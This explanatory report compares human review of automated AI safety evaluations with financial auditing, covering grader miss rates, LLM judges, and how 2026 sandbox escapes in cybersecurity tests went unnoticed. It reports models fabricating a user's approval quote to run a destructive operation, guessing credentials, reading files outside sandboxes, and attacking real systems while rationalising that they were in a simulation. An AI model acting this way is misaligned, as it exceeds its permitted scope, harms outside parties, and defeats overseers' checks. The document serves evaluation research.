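# Human Review of Automated AI Safety Evaluations: Evidence from Auditing

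## What do human reviewers do in an automated safety evaluation?

In an automated safety evaluation, software puts an AI model through prepared situations, records what the model does and grades the records. Developers run these tests before a release to learn whether a model will help with crimes, deceive its users or overstep its limits. Testing one model can produce tens of thousands of records. People read a small part of them, write a report and decide whether to release the model.

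Human reviewers are expected to catch the software's mistakes. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from financial auditing. Auditors used to check a company's books by sampling transactions by hand. Many now run software over every transaction, and researchers have long studied when auditors rely on such tools and when they stay skeptical.

A *transcript* is the full record of one test run of an AI model: the prompts, the replies, the visible reasoning and the actions the model took with tools. An *automated grader* is software, often a language model, that reads a transcript and gives a verdict or a score. A grader that is a language model is also called an LLM judge.

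### One evaluation from start to finish

Developers publish their test results in system cards, which Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defines as technical reports on how a company builds, tests and deploys an AI system. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1. Both names refer to the same model, but the Mythos version has looser safeguards. The card's alignment assessment looks for behavior that the developer and users would not want, and its central part is an "automated behavioral audit".

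The audit starts from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of which people wrote by hand. Staff can read the whole list at this stage, but it leaves out situations that nobody thought to write down. Anthropic acknowledges some of these gaps. The list has little on very long tasks, several AI agents working together, or languages other than English, and it has too few tasks that a model can finish only by breaking out of its test environment.

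A second AI model, the investigator, then runs the scenarios on the model under test. It can write the standing instructions, speak as the user, invent tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try a different approach. In the main runs, it can also give the model real tools on an isolated computer, called a *sandbox*. Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these sessions per model, and one session can hold dozens of separate conversations. No person takes part in the sessions. Someone who later reads a full transcript may still not learn whether the model behaved well because it thought it was being tested. Anthropic warns that flaws in a sandbox can reveal the test to a model, and its study of the model's internal activity found awareness of being tested that the model had not expressed.

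Next a judge model scores each transcript on several dozen dimensions, from help with fraud to flattery of the user. The judge for Mythos 5.1 was its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, which was also one of the two investigators. With three dozen dimensions, 4,100 transcripts would yield close to 150,000 scores, and people mostly see charts of the averages. The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for sexual content, and Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. The averages also hide rare failures, since one very bad session among 4,100 moves the average by less than 0.003 on a scale that tops out at 10.

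A score also does not show whether the test was run as labeled. Gray Swan, an outside firm that attacks Anthropic's models with planted instructions, found this kind of error in its figures for earlier cards. A default setting had changed, so runs labeled "without thinking" had let the newer models reason before they answered.

Other software in the same assessment picks out individual cases. Anthropic monitors its internal use of the model with an automated pipeline, which found the model working around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In one of these cases, a destructive operation needed the user's approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user. To catch this without software, a reader has to search the session and confirm that the user never wrote the sentence. Anthropic adds that the monitoring "did not surface" any overtly malicious action. That statement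 covers only what the pipeline flagged, so readers can't infer from it what the pipeline missed.

Anthropic describes the human part of its evaluation as expert review of "hundreds of transcripts sampled by a variety of means", alongside tens of thousands of targeted transcripts generated by its software. If those figures are 500 and 50,000, people read about one in a hundred. "A variety of means" doesn't specify how many of the reviewed transcripts the software had flagged and how many were chosen at random from those it had passed. This matters because reading flagged transcripts shows whether the grader was right to flag them, but reviewers can find problems it missed only by reading transcripts it passed.

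Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, manual review turned up exercises that rewarded destructive actions. In these exercises, the model would reach a login screen without a password and earn its reward by guessing one. Automated classifiers struggle with such cases because it is often unclear what counts as cheating in a complicated environment. Anthropic built a test for the behavior and found that all its production models guessed at credentials in every run. It then reviewed all its computer-use exercises and withdrew about half. Review also depends on the reviewer's skill. In the card's human-run tests of biological risk, users who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught its errors more often, while those who didn't know how carried the errors forward.

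In another case from the same card, an outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same evaluation.

Human reviewers finish by reaching a verdict and signing off on it. At Anthropic, software checked the human summary as well as the transcripts. Before publication, the company had Claude Mythos 5 compare a near-final draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. The resulting review described the draft as accurate, but as omitting some known gaps in the audit and covering two further observations by outside partners only in aggregate. Anthropic published the review and broadly agreed with it.

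The published verdict was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low rather than very low". This is a worse rating than before, although Mythos 5.1 had scored better on the audit than Mythos 5. The audit score was only one input to the judgment. The rating changed because of uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, which outside evaluators had caught and Anthropic's internal evaluations had not.

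*Claude Opus 4.6*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes who made that judgment for an earlier model. One team evaluated the model, another criticized the evaluation, the result went to a Responsible Scaling Officer, and the chief executive decided. Each person in such a chain sees a shorter document than the person before. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for the next version, Mowshowitz (2026) calls these risk determinations "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz also thinks the decisions are good most of the time.

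An outside evaluator's sign-off may cover less than it seems to. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions testing by outside evaluators in one sentence and record scores on the automated audit in the next. One of those evaluators was the research organization METR. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the misalignment risk at "low", but METR had not endorsed that rating. METR (2026) had ten business days of access for its capability tests, studied whether the model was speeding up AI research, and did not attempt to assess the model's alignment. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

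Some developers let software make more of the decision. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate for a company's marketing assistant. The gate promotes a new build if all five of its measures meet their thresholds, one of which requires at least 95% of safety tests to pass. It rejects a build if any measure falls below 70% of its threshold, and leaves anything in between to the engineers. Analysts also review flagged outputs from time to time. Over 38 runs the gate rejected two builds, both because answers lacked sources, and it would have promoted both without that measure. This is a small case and far from a frontier safety evaluation, but it shows that when people mainly review what the software flags, a fault that none of the five measures covers can pass without anyone reading the output.

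### Counting the errors

A check can go wrong in two ways. A *miss* (or false negative) is a real failure that the check passed. A *false alarm* (or false positive) is an acceptable item that it flagged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader goes through 10,000 transcripts and that 100 of them contain a real failure:

| | Real failure | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 (false alarms) | 575 |
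| Passed | 20 (misses) | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of real failures that the check catches (80 out of 100, or 80%). *Specificity* is the share of acceptable items that it passes (9,405 out of 9,900, or 95%). *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real failures (80 out of 575, or about 14%).

Precision is low because failures are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts were bad, the same grader would flag 800 of them along with 450 good ones, and precision would be 64%. When failures are rare, people who review flagged transcripts spend most of their time on false alarms.

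A real evaluator starts with only part of this table. The software reports the row totals, 575 flagged transcripts and 9,425 passed ones. Someone who reads all the flagged transcripts and judges them correctly can split the first row into correct flags and false alarms, and so calculate precision. Calculating recall also requires the number of misses, and the 20 misses are scattered among the passed transcripts, about one in every 470.

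The same caution applies to published failure rates. One of Anthropic's classifiers is meant to flag training episodes in which the model's final report contradicts what it did. Anthropic built it for high precision, so it flags only clear-cut cases. It flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes in a set of environments that earlier models had also trained in. That rate is useful for comparing models, but it is closer to a lower bound on how often the model misreports its work, because the classifier doesn't flag less clear cases.

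### Deference

*Deference* means accepting a tool's verdict in place of one's own examination. Researchers call the resulting errors automation bias and divide them into errors of omission and errors of commission.

In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a reviewer might skim a transcript with reassuring scores and never check whether the user really wrote the approval that the model quotes. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong flag. A grader might mark an ordinary chemistry question as a request for help with a weapon, and the reviewer copies the verdict into the report. Omission is probably more dangerous in a safety evaluation, because an unflagged failure may get only a skim, while someone at least takes a second look at a wrong flag.

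Unread transcripts are a separate problem. If reviewers read only flagged items, even the most suspicious of them will find none of the 20 misses in the table. Training reviewers to be less deferential will not fix this, because the fault is in the design of the review.

People can also make the opposite error and give advice less weight because it comes from a machine. Researchers call this *algorithm aversion*. A reviewer who does this might dismiss a correct flag.

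### How financial auditing works

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements present a true and fair view of its affairs. In practice, a true and fair view means that the statements contain no *material* misstatement, which is an error or fraud large enough to change what a reader would decide. The auditor offers reasonable assurance rather than a guarantee.

Auditors can rarely examine everything, so they test a sample of items and use it to draw a conclusion about the whole set, the *population*. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), compared the methods of seven large firms. Firms generally decide in advance how confident they need to be, requiring 90 to 95% confidence where the risk of misstatement is significant and as little as 33 to 50% where it is low. In practice, the FRC found teams in the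 small set of audits it looked at reducing their samples because of other work, usually without explaining why that work justified the reduction. Still, an auditor's sample has a stated purpose and a rule for projecting its errors onto the population, both of which are missing when a review is described only as covering "hundreds of transcripts".

Junior auditors do much of the testing and write up each test in working papers, which together make up the audit file. A senior colleague reads the papers, sends back questions and marks them as reviewed. A manager may then do the same, and a partner signs the audit opinion. These reviewers mostly see the junior's account of the evidence. If the junior misread an invoice and recorded it as correct, its entry in the file looks the same as the entry for an invoice that really was correct.

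*Professional skepticism* is the duty to keep a questioning mind throughout an audit and to assess evidence critically, even when it comes from managers the auditor has no reason to distrust. Auditors find this hard to sustain. The FRC's *The use of Technology in the audit of financial statements* (2020) reports that inspectors most often fault auditors for challenging management too weakly, which happens partly because auditors tend to design tests that confirm management's numbers.

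Auditors first brought software into this work with *audit data analytic tests*, which search a company's data for patterns or anomalies. A ledger entry made at midnight by someone who never makes entries would be a *red flag*, a sign of a possible problem that needs investigation. In 2017 the FRC found that British firms got evidence from these tools mainly when testing journal entries, the individual postings in a company's ledger. By 2020 the largest firms used the tools routinely, and inspectors expected most of the major audits they examined to use them in other areas too. The FRC's later review of sampling found that it was still prevalent.

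It was harder to establish whether the tools improved audits. Firms tended to record that staff had opened a tool, not what it contributed to the evidence. The FRC saw auditors understand their clients' revenue much better, but it did not see heavier use of analytics on revenue lead to significant corrections. The revenue figures may have been mostly right. But most of the revenue problems that inspectors found were in complex areas where analytics was not the main test, so auditors may have used the software most in the areas with the fewest problems to find.

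### How far the comparison goes

| Financial audit | AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Transaction | Transcript |
| Audit data analytic test | Automated grader |
| Red flag | Flagged transcript |
| Audit file | Evaluation log |
| Senior who reviews the file | Expert who reads selected transcripts |
| Signed audit opinion | Risk verdict in a system card |

Auditing and safety evaluation differ most in who issues the final judgment. An outside firm signs an audit opinion, whereas Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house and issued the verdict itself. Three other differences also limit what evaluators can learn from audit research.

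Auditors work from agreed accounting rules. If a company books a sale in the wrong year, a written standard makes that an error, and two competent auditors will usually agree. Evaluators often lack such a standard. The partner who caught Fable 5.1 outside its sandbox called it a borderline case. In the same card's chemical-weapons tests, two experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and a third gave it zero on the same scale, though they were rating scenarios they had created themselves, which may explain some of the gap. The "real failure" column in the table of counts is therefore less reliable for transcripts than for invoices. Some accounting also depends on judgment, such as estimating the final cost of a long construction contract, and there the FRC found auditors struggling to challenge management. Evidence from that kind of audit work probably applies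 best to safety evaluations.

Auditors can also seek evidence from outside parties. They can ask a customer to confirm a debt or a bank to confirm a balance, and the company does not control the answer. Evaluators cannot do this in a simulated scenario, because the investigator model made up the outside parties. Logs from a real sandbox help, as do methods that examine a model's internal activity. Unlike auditors, evaluators can also run the same scenario many times.

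Audit research mostly tests people on paper cases. Participants read a few pages about an invented company, often with an error the researchers have planted, and say what they would do. Because the researchers know where the error is, they can count how many participants miss it. But the participants have no client to keep happy and no audit partner waiting for the file. These studies can show that a change in the tool changes people's judgments, but they are a poor guide to how large that effect would be in someone who reads hundreds of transcripts a week.

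## What do automated graders miss?

Automated graders tend to miss the same kinds of failure every time they run, which makes their misses harder to fix than random ones. If a grader missed a fifth of all failures at random, running it twice and counting every failure flagged in either run would cut the misses to about 4% of failures. Rerunning it doesn't help if it misses those failures because its instructions don't cover them, since it will pass the same transcripts every time.

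Recent studies point to four reasons automated graders miss failures. The *rubric*, the list of points a grader scores, may not cover the failure. The failure may appear only across several turns of a conversation. The evidence may be missing from the text the grader reads. Something other than the content may affect the verdict.

### Why high agreement can hide low recall

Developers usually check a grader by having people label some items and measuring how often the grader agrees with them. When failures are rare, this agreement rate is a poor guide to recall. If 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain real failures, a grader that catches 5 of them and raises 10 false alarms will agree with people 97.5% of the time, but its recall will be 25%. A grader that passed every transcript would agree 98% of the time.

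*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) gives an example from Microsoft. Annotators labeled each of 1,250 chatbot answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, making 5,000 decisions in total. They marked the answer as harmful in 146 of those decisions. Two language models then graded the same answers. The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Recall | Precision |
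|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.4% | 47.9% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.2% | 32.2% | 38.8% |
| Software that calls everything safe | 97.1% | 0% | – |

GPT-5 caught 70 of the 146 harmful cases. DeepSeek agreed with people more often but caught fewer, so a developer choosing between them by agreement would have picked the one that misses more. Both models date from 2025, and newer graders may do better, but when failures are rare, any grader can agree with people on most cases and still miss a large share of the failures.

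Automated graders can also accept too much invalid work. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, had 14 language models check feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. They recognized over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. Because most of the models accepted most of the invalid feedback, a majority vote only cut the largest error in a model's estimated quality from 17.6% to 14.8%. Treating feedback as invalid when at least four models rejected it cut that error to 2.8%.

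A published miss rate can mislead if it uses the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that its automated judge "misses 1 in 10 violations", based on 270 chatbot responses that two experts labeled. The judge missed 26 violations, which is 9.6% of all 270 responses, including the safe ones. The paper's other figures imply that about 195 responses were violations, so the judge missed about 13% of violations.

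### Failures outside the rubric

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a commercial AI agent that takes food and drink orders by chat. A customer can ask about the menu, change the cart, mention an allergy and then confirm the order. The test conversations were for a Singapore coffee brand, in English and Mandarin, and had five to nine customer turns each. A language model graded each conversation pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate software gate decided whether the conversation as a whole had failed.

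To find what the software missed, an analyst read the full conversations and the agent's tool calls, and counted a problem as a pattern only if it recurred. In the largest batch, a further check, designed to refute each finding, confirmed 85 of 147 suspected problems.

In one batch, the automated system caught two of the nine patterns the analyst found. With only nine patterns, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 6% to 55%. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, the system's gate flagged nothing, while the analyst confirmed 23 separate defects. Judging by the conversation numbers, the smaller batch seems to be part of the larger one. If so, the two catches probably came from a log of low scores rather than the gate.

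The language model recorded many problems, but its notes and scores had no effect on the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. In 220 conversations, the model wrote bug notes on 125, and 114 of these notes described trouble with the cart or the confirmation step. The rubric had no category for either, so the model scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate's 0% is therefore mostly due to a fault in how engineers connected the parts. The model's own recall is unknown because Zhang and colleagues don't match its notes to the 23 defects. For a human reviewer, the notes would have been far more useful than the gate's verdicts.

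Half of the 30 patterns that people confirmed across all batches, including both safety patterns, belonged to categories missing from the rubric. In one conversation, a customer said they had a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would first check the cart for dairy. The model classified this case under brand voice too.

A rubric can also name a failure but be open to two readings. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared human scores with those of two LLM judges for AI agents that talk to customers. In telecom, the human scores on two safety measures were several times the judges' scores. When an agent made the safe move in a risky case and transferred the customer to a person, the judges sometimes gave it credit and sometimes marked it down for not finishing the task itself. The evidence was weaker in retail, where the direction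 of the gap depended on which annotator served as the reference.

### Failures that span several turns

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the ordering agent's defects by how much of the conversation a reader needs to see. They rated detection as medium for some problems visible in a single reply, such as a made-up statistic or an answer in the wrong language. They rated it low for phantom items in the cart, very low for faults in the confirmation step, and close to none for problems that require reading the whole session. In one example of the last kind, a customer asks the price of a flat white, asks two questions about coffee strength and then says to confirm the order. A grader has to go back three turns to what the agent had offered in order to judge its response.

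These are the researchers' ratings, not measured rates. They also conflate whether the model detected a problem with whether the system reported it. The researchers rated detection of faults in the confirmation step "very low", yet 105 of the 125 bug notes were about confirmations and similar safeguards. The model could evidently compare turns in at least some of these cases, so part of the decline probably comes from the missing rubric categories.

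An automated grader can judge short agent transcripts about as well as a person can. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people labeled each of 160 four-turn runs as safe or unsafe and agreed on 80% of them. A GPT-5.4 judge matched the individual human labels 78% of the time, and 85% of the time on runs where the two people agreed. These runs are much shorter than Anthropic's audit sessions, which can hold dozens of separate conversations.

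### Evidence that the grader does not see

If a failure leaves no trace in the text that a grader reads, the grader can't catch it except by luck. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured this with AI agents that work in electronic health records. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 copies of them, each with one planted error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped lab test. Six open-weight models judged the originals and the copies separately.

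A judge's score was the share of faulty copies it flagged minus the share of matching originals it flagged. A judge that can't tell them apart scores 0, even if it flags everything, and a perfect judge scores 1. The table shows the results for errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged, when the judges were told to check each step.

| What the judge reads | Score | Correct runs flagged |
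|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 39% |
| Also the record system's replies | 0.81 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 6% |

The record system's replies greatly affected both the score and the false alarms. The agent's reasoning added nothing overall, but it lowered the score by 0.18 on runs where the agent misreported a clinical value. Perhaps the reasoning repeated the wrong value as if it were correct. The next section covers another case in which a model's own reasoning misled a monitor.

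The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 runs in which Ghafouri had removed a required lab check. LLM judges combined with a rule-based checker that had access to the full health records caught 97% of the planted errors. That rate is probably optimistic, because the checker tests for much the same errors that Ghafouri planted.

The marketing assistant's release gate from the previous section provides a test without planted errors. Maiorano gave 60 cases, 20 that the gate had failed and 40 that it had passed, to an LLM judge and two people who did not know the gate's verdicts. The judge accepted 13 of the 20 failed cases. The gate had failed nine of these for slowness and four for taking the wrong path through the system, faults that do not show in the text of a reply. The judge also rejected nine of the 40 cases the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features and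 cut-off answers. The gate and the judge missed different failures, so using both would catch more than either alone.

The two people agreed with the gate on 67% and 63% of the cases, little better than the judge, which agreed with it on 63%. A human reviewer can't recover evidence that the record leaves out.

### Graders swayed by something other than the content

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders change their verdicts when they are told what the verdicts will lead to. Three open-weight models labeled the same 1,520 answers, which ranged from clearly safe to openly harmful, as safe or unsafe. Each model graded the set four times. One run used neutral instructions, and the other three each added a short statement that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to release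 to millions of users.

All three statements made the graders more lenient, by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points on average, according to the paper. The largest shift on the safety benchmarks came when a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 graded subtly harmful answers. It labeled 33.1% of them unsafe under neutral instructions and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide release. The researchers had expected that statement to make graders stricter.

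The typical effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest. In the paper's detailed results for its two safety benchmarks, the average shifts range from 0.3 to 2.6 points, and on one benchmark the release statement made DeepSeek-R1 slightly stricter. The drop from 33.1% to 23.3% is also the most extreme of 72 comparisons, and it comes from a model whose answers vary somewhat from run to run. Some of the leniency was an improvement, because on one benchmark the graders wrongly flagged fewer safe answers. Still, a shift of a few points could matter to a developer whose model is close to a threshold, and leaving the consequences out of the grader's instructions takes no extra work.

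DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of these reasoning texts for signs that the model was considering the consequences, and found none. If that is right, a reviewer who reads the grader's reasoning will see what looks like an ordinary assessment. However, the search terms included everyday words such as "production" and "consequence", some of which should appear by chance in thousands of texts about harmful requests. A count of zero may therefore mean that the search didn't work properly.

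An answer's framing can also affect a grader's accuracy. In the Microsoft data, 63 of GPT-5's 76 misses involved an educational, medical, fictional or similar framing, as did 89 of its 233 false alarms, so the grader had trouble with context in both directions. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the users' prompts, which were much shorter than the answers, its recall was 92%.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found AI graders more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The language and style of an answer also affected how consistent the verdicts were. Before relying on a grader, an evaluator can test for this by giving it the same content in several styles. Earlier verdicts can also sway AI graders, as a later section describes.

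A few examples in a judge's instructions can sometimes change the balance of its errors. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, a judge called Fanar missed violations 14 to 20 times as often as it raised false alarms. With worked examples in its prompt, the ratio fell to about five to one. Another judge's built-in safety filter stopped it from grading a disproportionate share of the violations.

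### How closely graders match people

Automated graders do well when the question is narrow and they are given the evidence needed to answer it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, built an AI system for brain-imaging research and used language models to grade its output. They checked a random fifth of the graded items by hand and agreed with 261 of the 272 verdicts (96%). The other 11 were off by one step on the grading scale, and nine of those were too strict. Because the random sample included favorable verdicts, the audit could have found problems the grader missed as well as false alarms.

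That result may not carry over to safety tests. In 245 of the 272 items, the grader only had to decide whether a cited source supported a claim. The auditors also appear to have seen the automated verdict while making their own judgments, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

In the same project's study of schizophrenia, a coding agent counted any statistically significant result as support for a hypothesis, even if the effect was in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The automated review missed this error because it had no check on the direction of results, much as the ordering agent's rubric had no category for a faulty confirmation. A person found the error by inspecting the code and outputs. After the correction, the hypothesis had support in 12 of 24 comparisons instead of nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues then added a check on the direction of results.

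Agreement is often a little lower on safety tests. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations that include images, used Claude Opus 5.5 as its grader. The grader matched a manual audit on 269 of 300 safety decisions (89.7%), a good result from a recent model, but this figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

Some graders' errors are mostly false alarms. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), automated judges flagged 352 responses to harmless prompts, and people found only 45 harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges graded answers to adversarial prompts with near-chance accuracy, mainly because of false alarms. But its annotators labeled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, so they could not count what that judge missed.

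Two graders that agree may share the same blind spots. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with research misconduct, two LLM judges gave the same verdict on 96.3% of more than 20,000 responses. Pairs of people who labeled 1,000 responses agreed 90.5% to 93.2% of the time. Both the LLM judges and the people agreed least on requests whose purpose was concealed.

All of these comparisons treat human labels as the truth, but people also disagree with each other. In the release-gate study, the two human raters agreed on 83% of the 60 cases, when chance would have produced about 74% agreement given how often each accepted an answer. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was only 0.36. The LLM judge agreed with one rater on 80% of the cases and with the other on 73%, so it differed from them only somewhat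 more than they differed from each other. With so few cases and so much disagreement between the raters, Maiorano's data can't establish whether the judge or the people were better at spotting bad answers.

People also overlook failures. Two annotators read the same 80 conversations with the ordering agent without seeing any automated verdict. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, including eight that both flagged. If all 16 flagged conversations had defects, the second annotator missed seven. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat their count of defects as a minimum. When people and software overlook the same failures, a grader's measured recall is too high. Statistical corrections based on that recall, which a later section covers, will carry the same error.

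## How did real intrusions go unnoticed in evaluation transcripts?

A failure can go unnoticed even when the transcript records it in full. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic's models broke into the computer systems of outside organizations. The transcripts contained the evidence, but nobody noticed until late July, about six months after the first break-in.

The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, which measure how well a model can hack. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag, from another machine. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an outside company, Irregular, built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup, and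 the machines were online without either company knowing. Anthropic counted seven runs in which a model attacked real systems, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Anthropic reviewed few of these evaluations. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The biggest gap in review was in tests run with outside partners. The results of the exercises didn't reveal the intrusions either, because whether a model captured the flag doesn't show which other systems it accessed.

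A person who read the right transcript would probably have seen the problem. In all four runs against one company, the model eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the company was real, and carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it was on a simulated one. But that transcript is 1,881 actions long, and someone who drew 500 transcripts at random from the 141,006 that Anthropic searched in July would have had about a 2% chance of drawing any of the six bad runs.

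The intrusions were rare partly because the conditions for them were rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests, and that the model acted beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. When Anthropic later rebuilt the conditions of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, though the software running the simulation was set up to provoke it. Reviewers would have needed far fewer transcripts if they had concentrated on exercises with an open connection, but they couldn't do that because they thought the connection was closed.

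### Three searches

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23. It saw signs of internet access that day, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations, and had identified three incidents by the end of the next day. Some of the evidence had been available since April, but nobody found it until they had a reason to look.

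This first search covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to look through the records, a method it calls agentic search, because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Anthropic reported three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April.

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents, staff found a set that the July search had missed. These transcripts also came from runs with internet access. Staff scanned them and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

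Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. These included training records and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

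People could not have done that second reading. At five minutes per transcript, 9.2 million transcripts would take one person nearly 400 years of full-time work. People instead decided which records to search and what to search for, then examined the few cases that remained.

The third search makes another large incident less likely but can't rule one out. The first scan set aside about 472 million transcripts, which would include any intrusion that left none of the expected signs. Finding the four incidents again was a useful but small test of the search. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The search also doesn't rule out milder cases. In a separate check of its recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found that models had made use of several misconfigured sandboxes,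 though without compromising any outside system.

### Records that the search never covered

Auditors would call the August discovery a problem of *completeness*, meaning whether a set of records includes everything it should. An auditor who tests only the entries in a sales ledger can't find a sale that the company left out, however carefully they test. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from a separate record, such as delivery notes, and check that each delivery appears in the ledger.

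Even a grader with perfect recall would have missed the January incident in July, because nobody gave it the transcript.

The incidents happened because people were wrong about which machines were online, and Anthropic may have repeated that mistake when it chose which records to search. In July, it described the 141,006 runs as those "where Claude could have obtained internet access", but in September it described them as runs in which it had *believed* this was possible. A search limited to those runs could miss any that were wrongly thought to be offline. The later search depended less on that judgment because it covered records from all kinds of work and looked for traces of the internet in the transcripts themselves.

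An evaluator could check whether its transcripts are complete as an auditor would, by starting from a record kept for another purpose. Bills for computing time list the runs, and network logs list the connections that test machines made. A run that appears in the bills but not in the transcripts would need an explanation. Anthropic got a similar benefit incidentally when it had to assemble a set of files for an outsider.

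These methods assume that the records are intact. If a model can edit its own log, even a search of every transcript may miss what it did. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal their actions in the four incidents, which made the incidents easier to find. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and argued that developers should protect the tools that record it as critical security infrastructure.

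### The model's word as evidence

The July report also relied heavily on what the models had written about their situation. Anthropic concluded that the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had good reason to blame the setup, since the models had been given false information about the internet. But its evidence for what the models believed was mostly their own reasoning, in which they repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation.

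In September, Anthropic revised this account, writing that it should have avoided such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It attributed the incidents partly to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

Under auditing rules, a manager's word is not sufficient evidence by itself, even in writing. Anthropic had no customer or bank to ask for confirmation, as an auditor might, but it found other ways to test the model's account.

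Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system, so the model could evidently recognize such evidence. During the incident, however, it had clearly identified it as real only three times, or after about 1% of its actions.

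In another experiment, researchers added stronger evidence that the internet was real, then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. It acknowledged that the target might be real more often, with the share of reruns rising from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its actions. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live host on the public internet stopped it from continuing by its original route.

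How researchers asked also affected the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when told that its operators would not read the reply. Anthropic doesn't consider this a large effect. But an auditor would stop relying on a manager's answers if the manager said one thing in private and another in a meeting.

The July report expressed cautious optimism about newer models, partly because Anthropic's internal research model had stopped its attack after realizing that its target was real. In the new tests, researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, and it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky. Anyone who had read only the original transcript, however carefully, would have judged the model too favorably.

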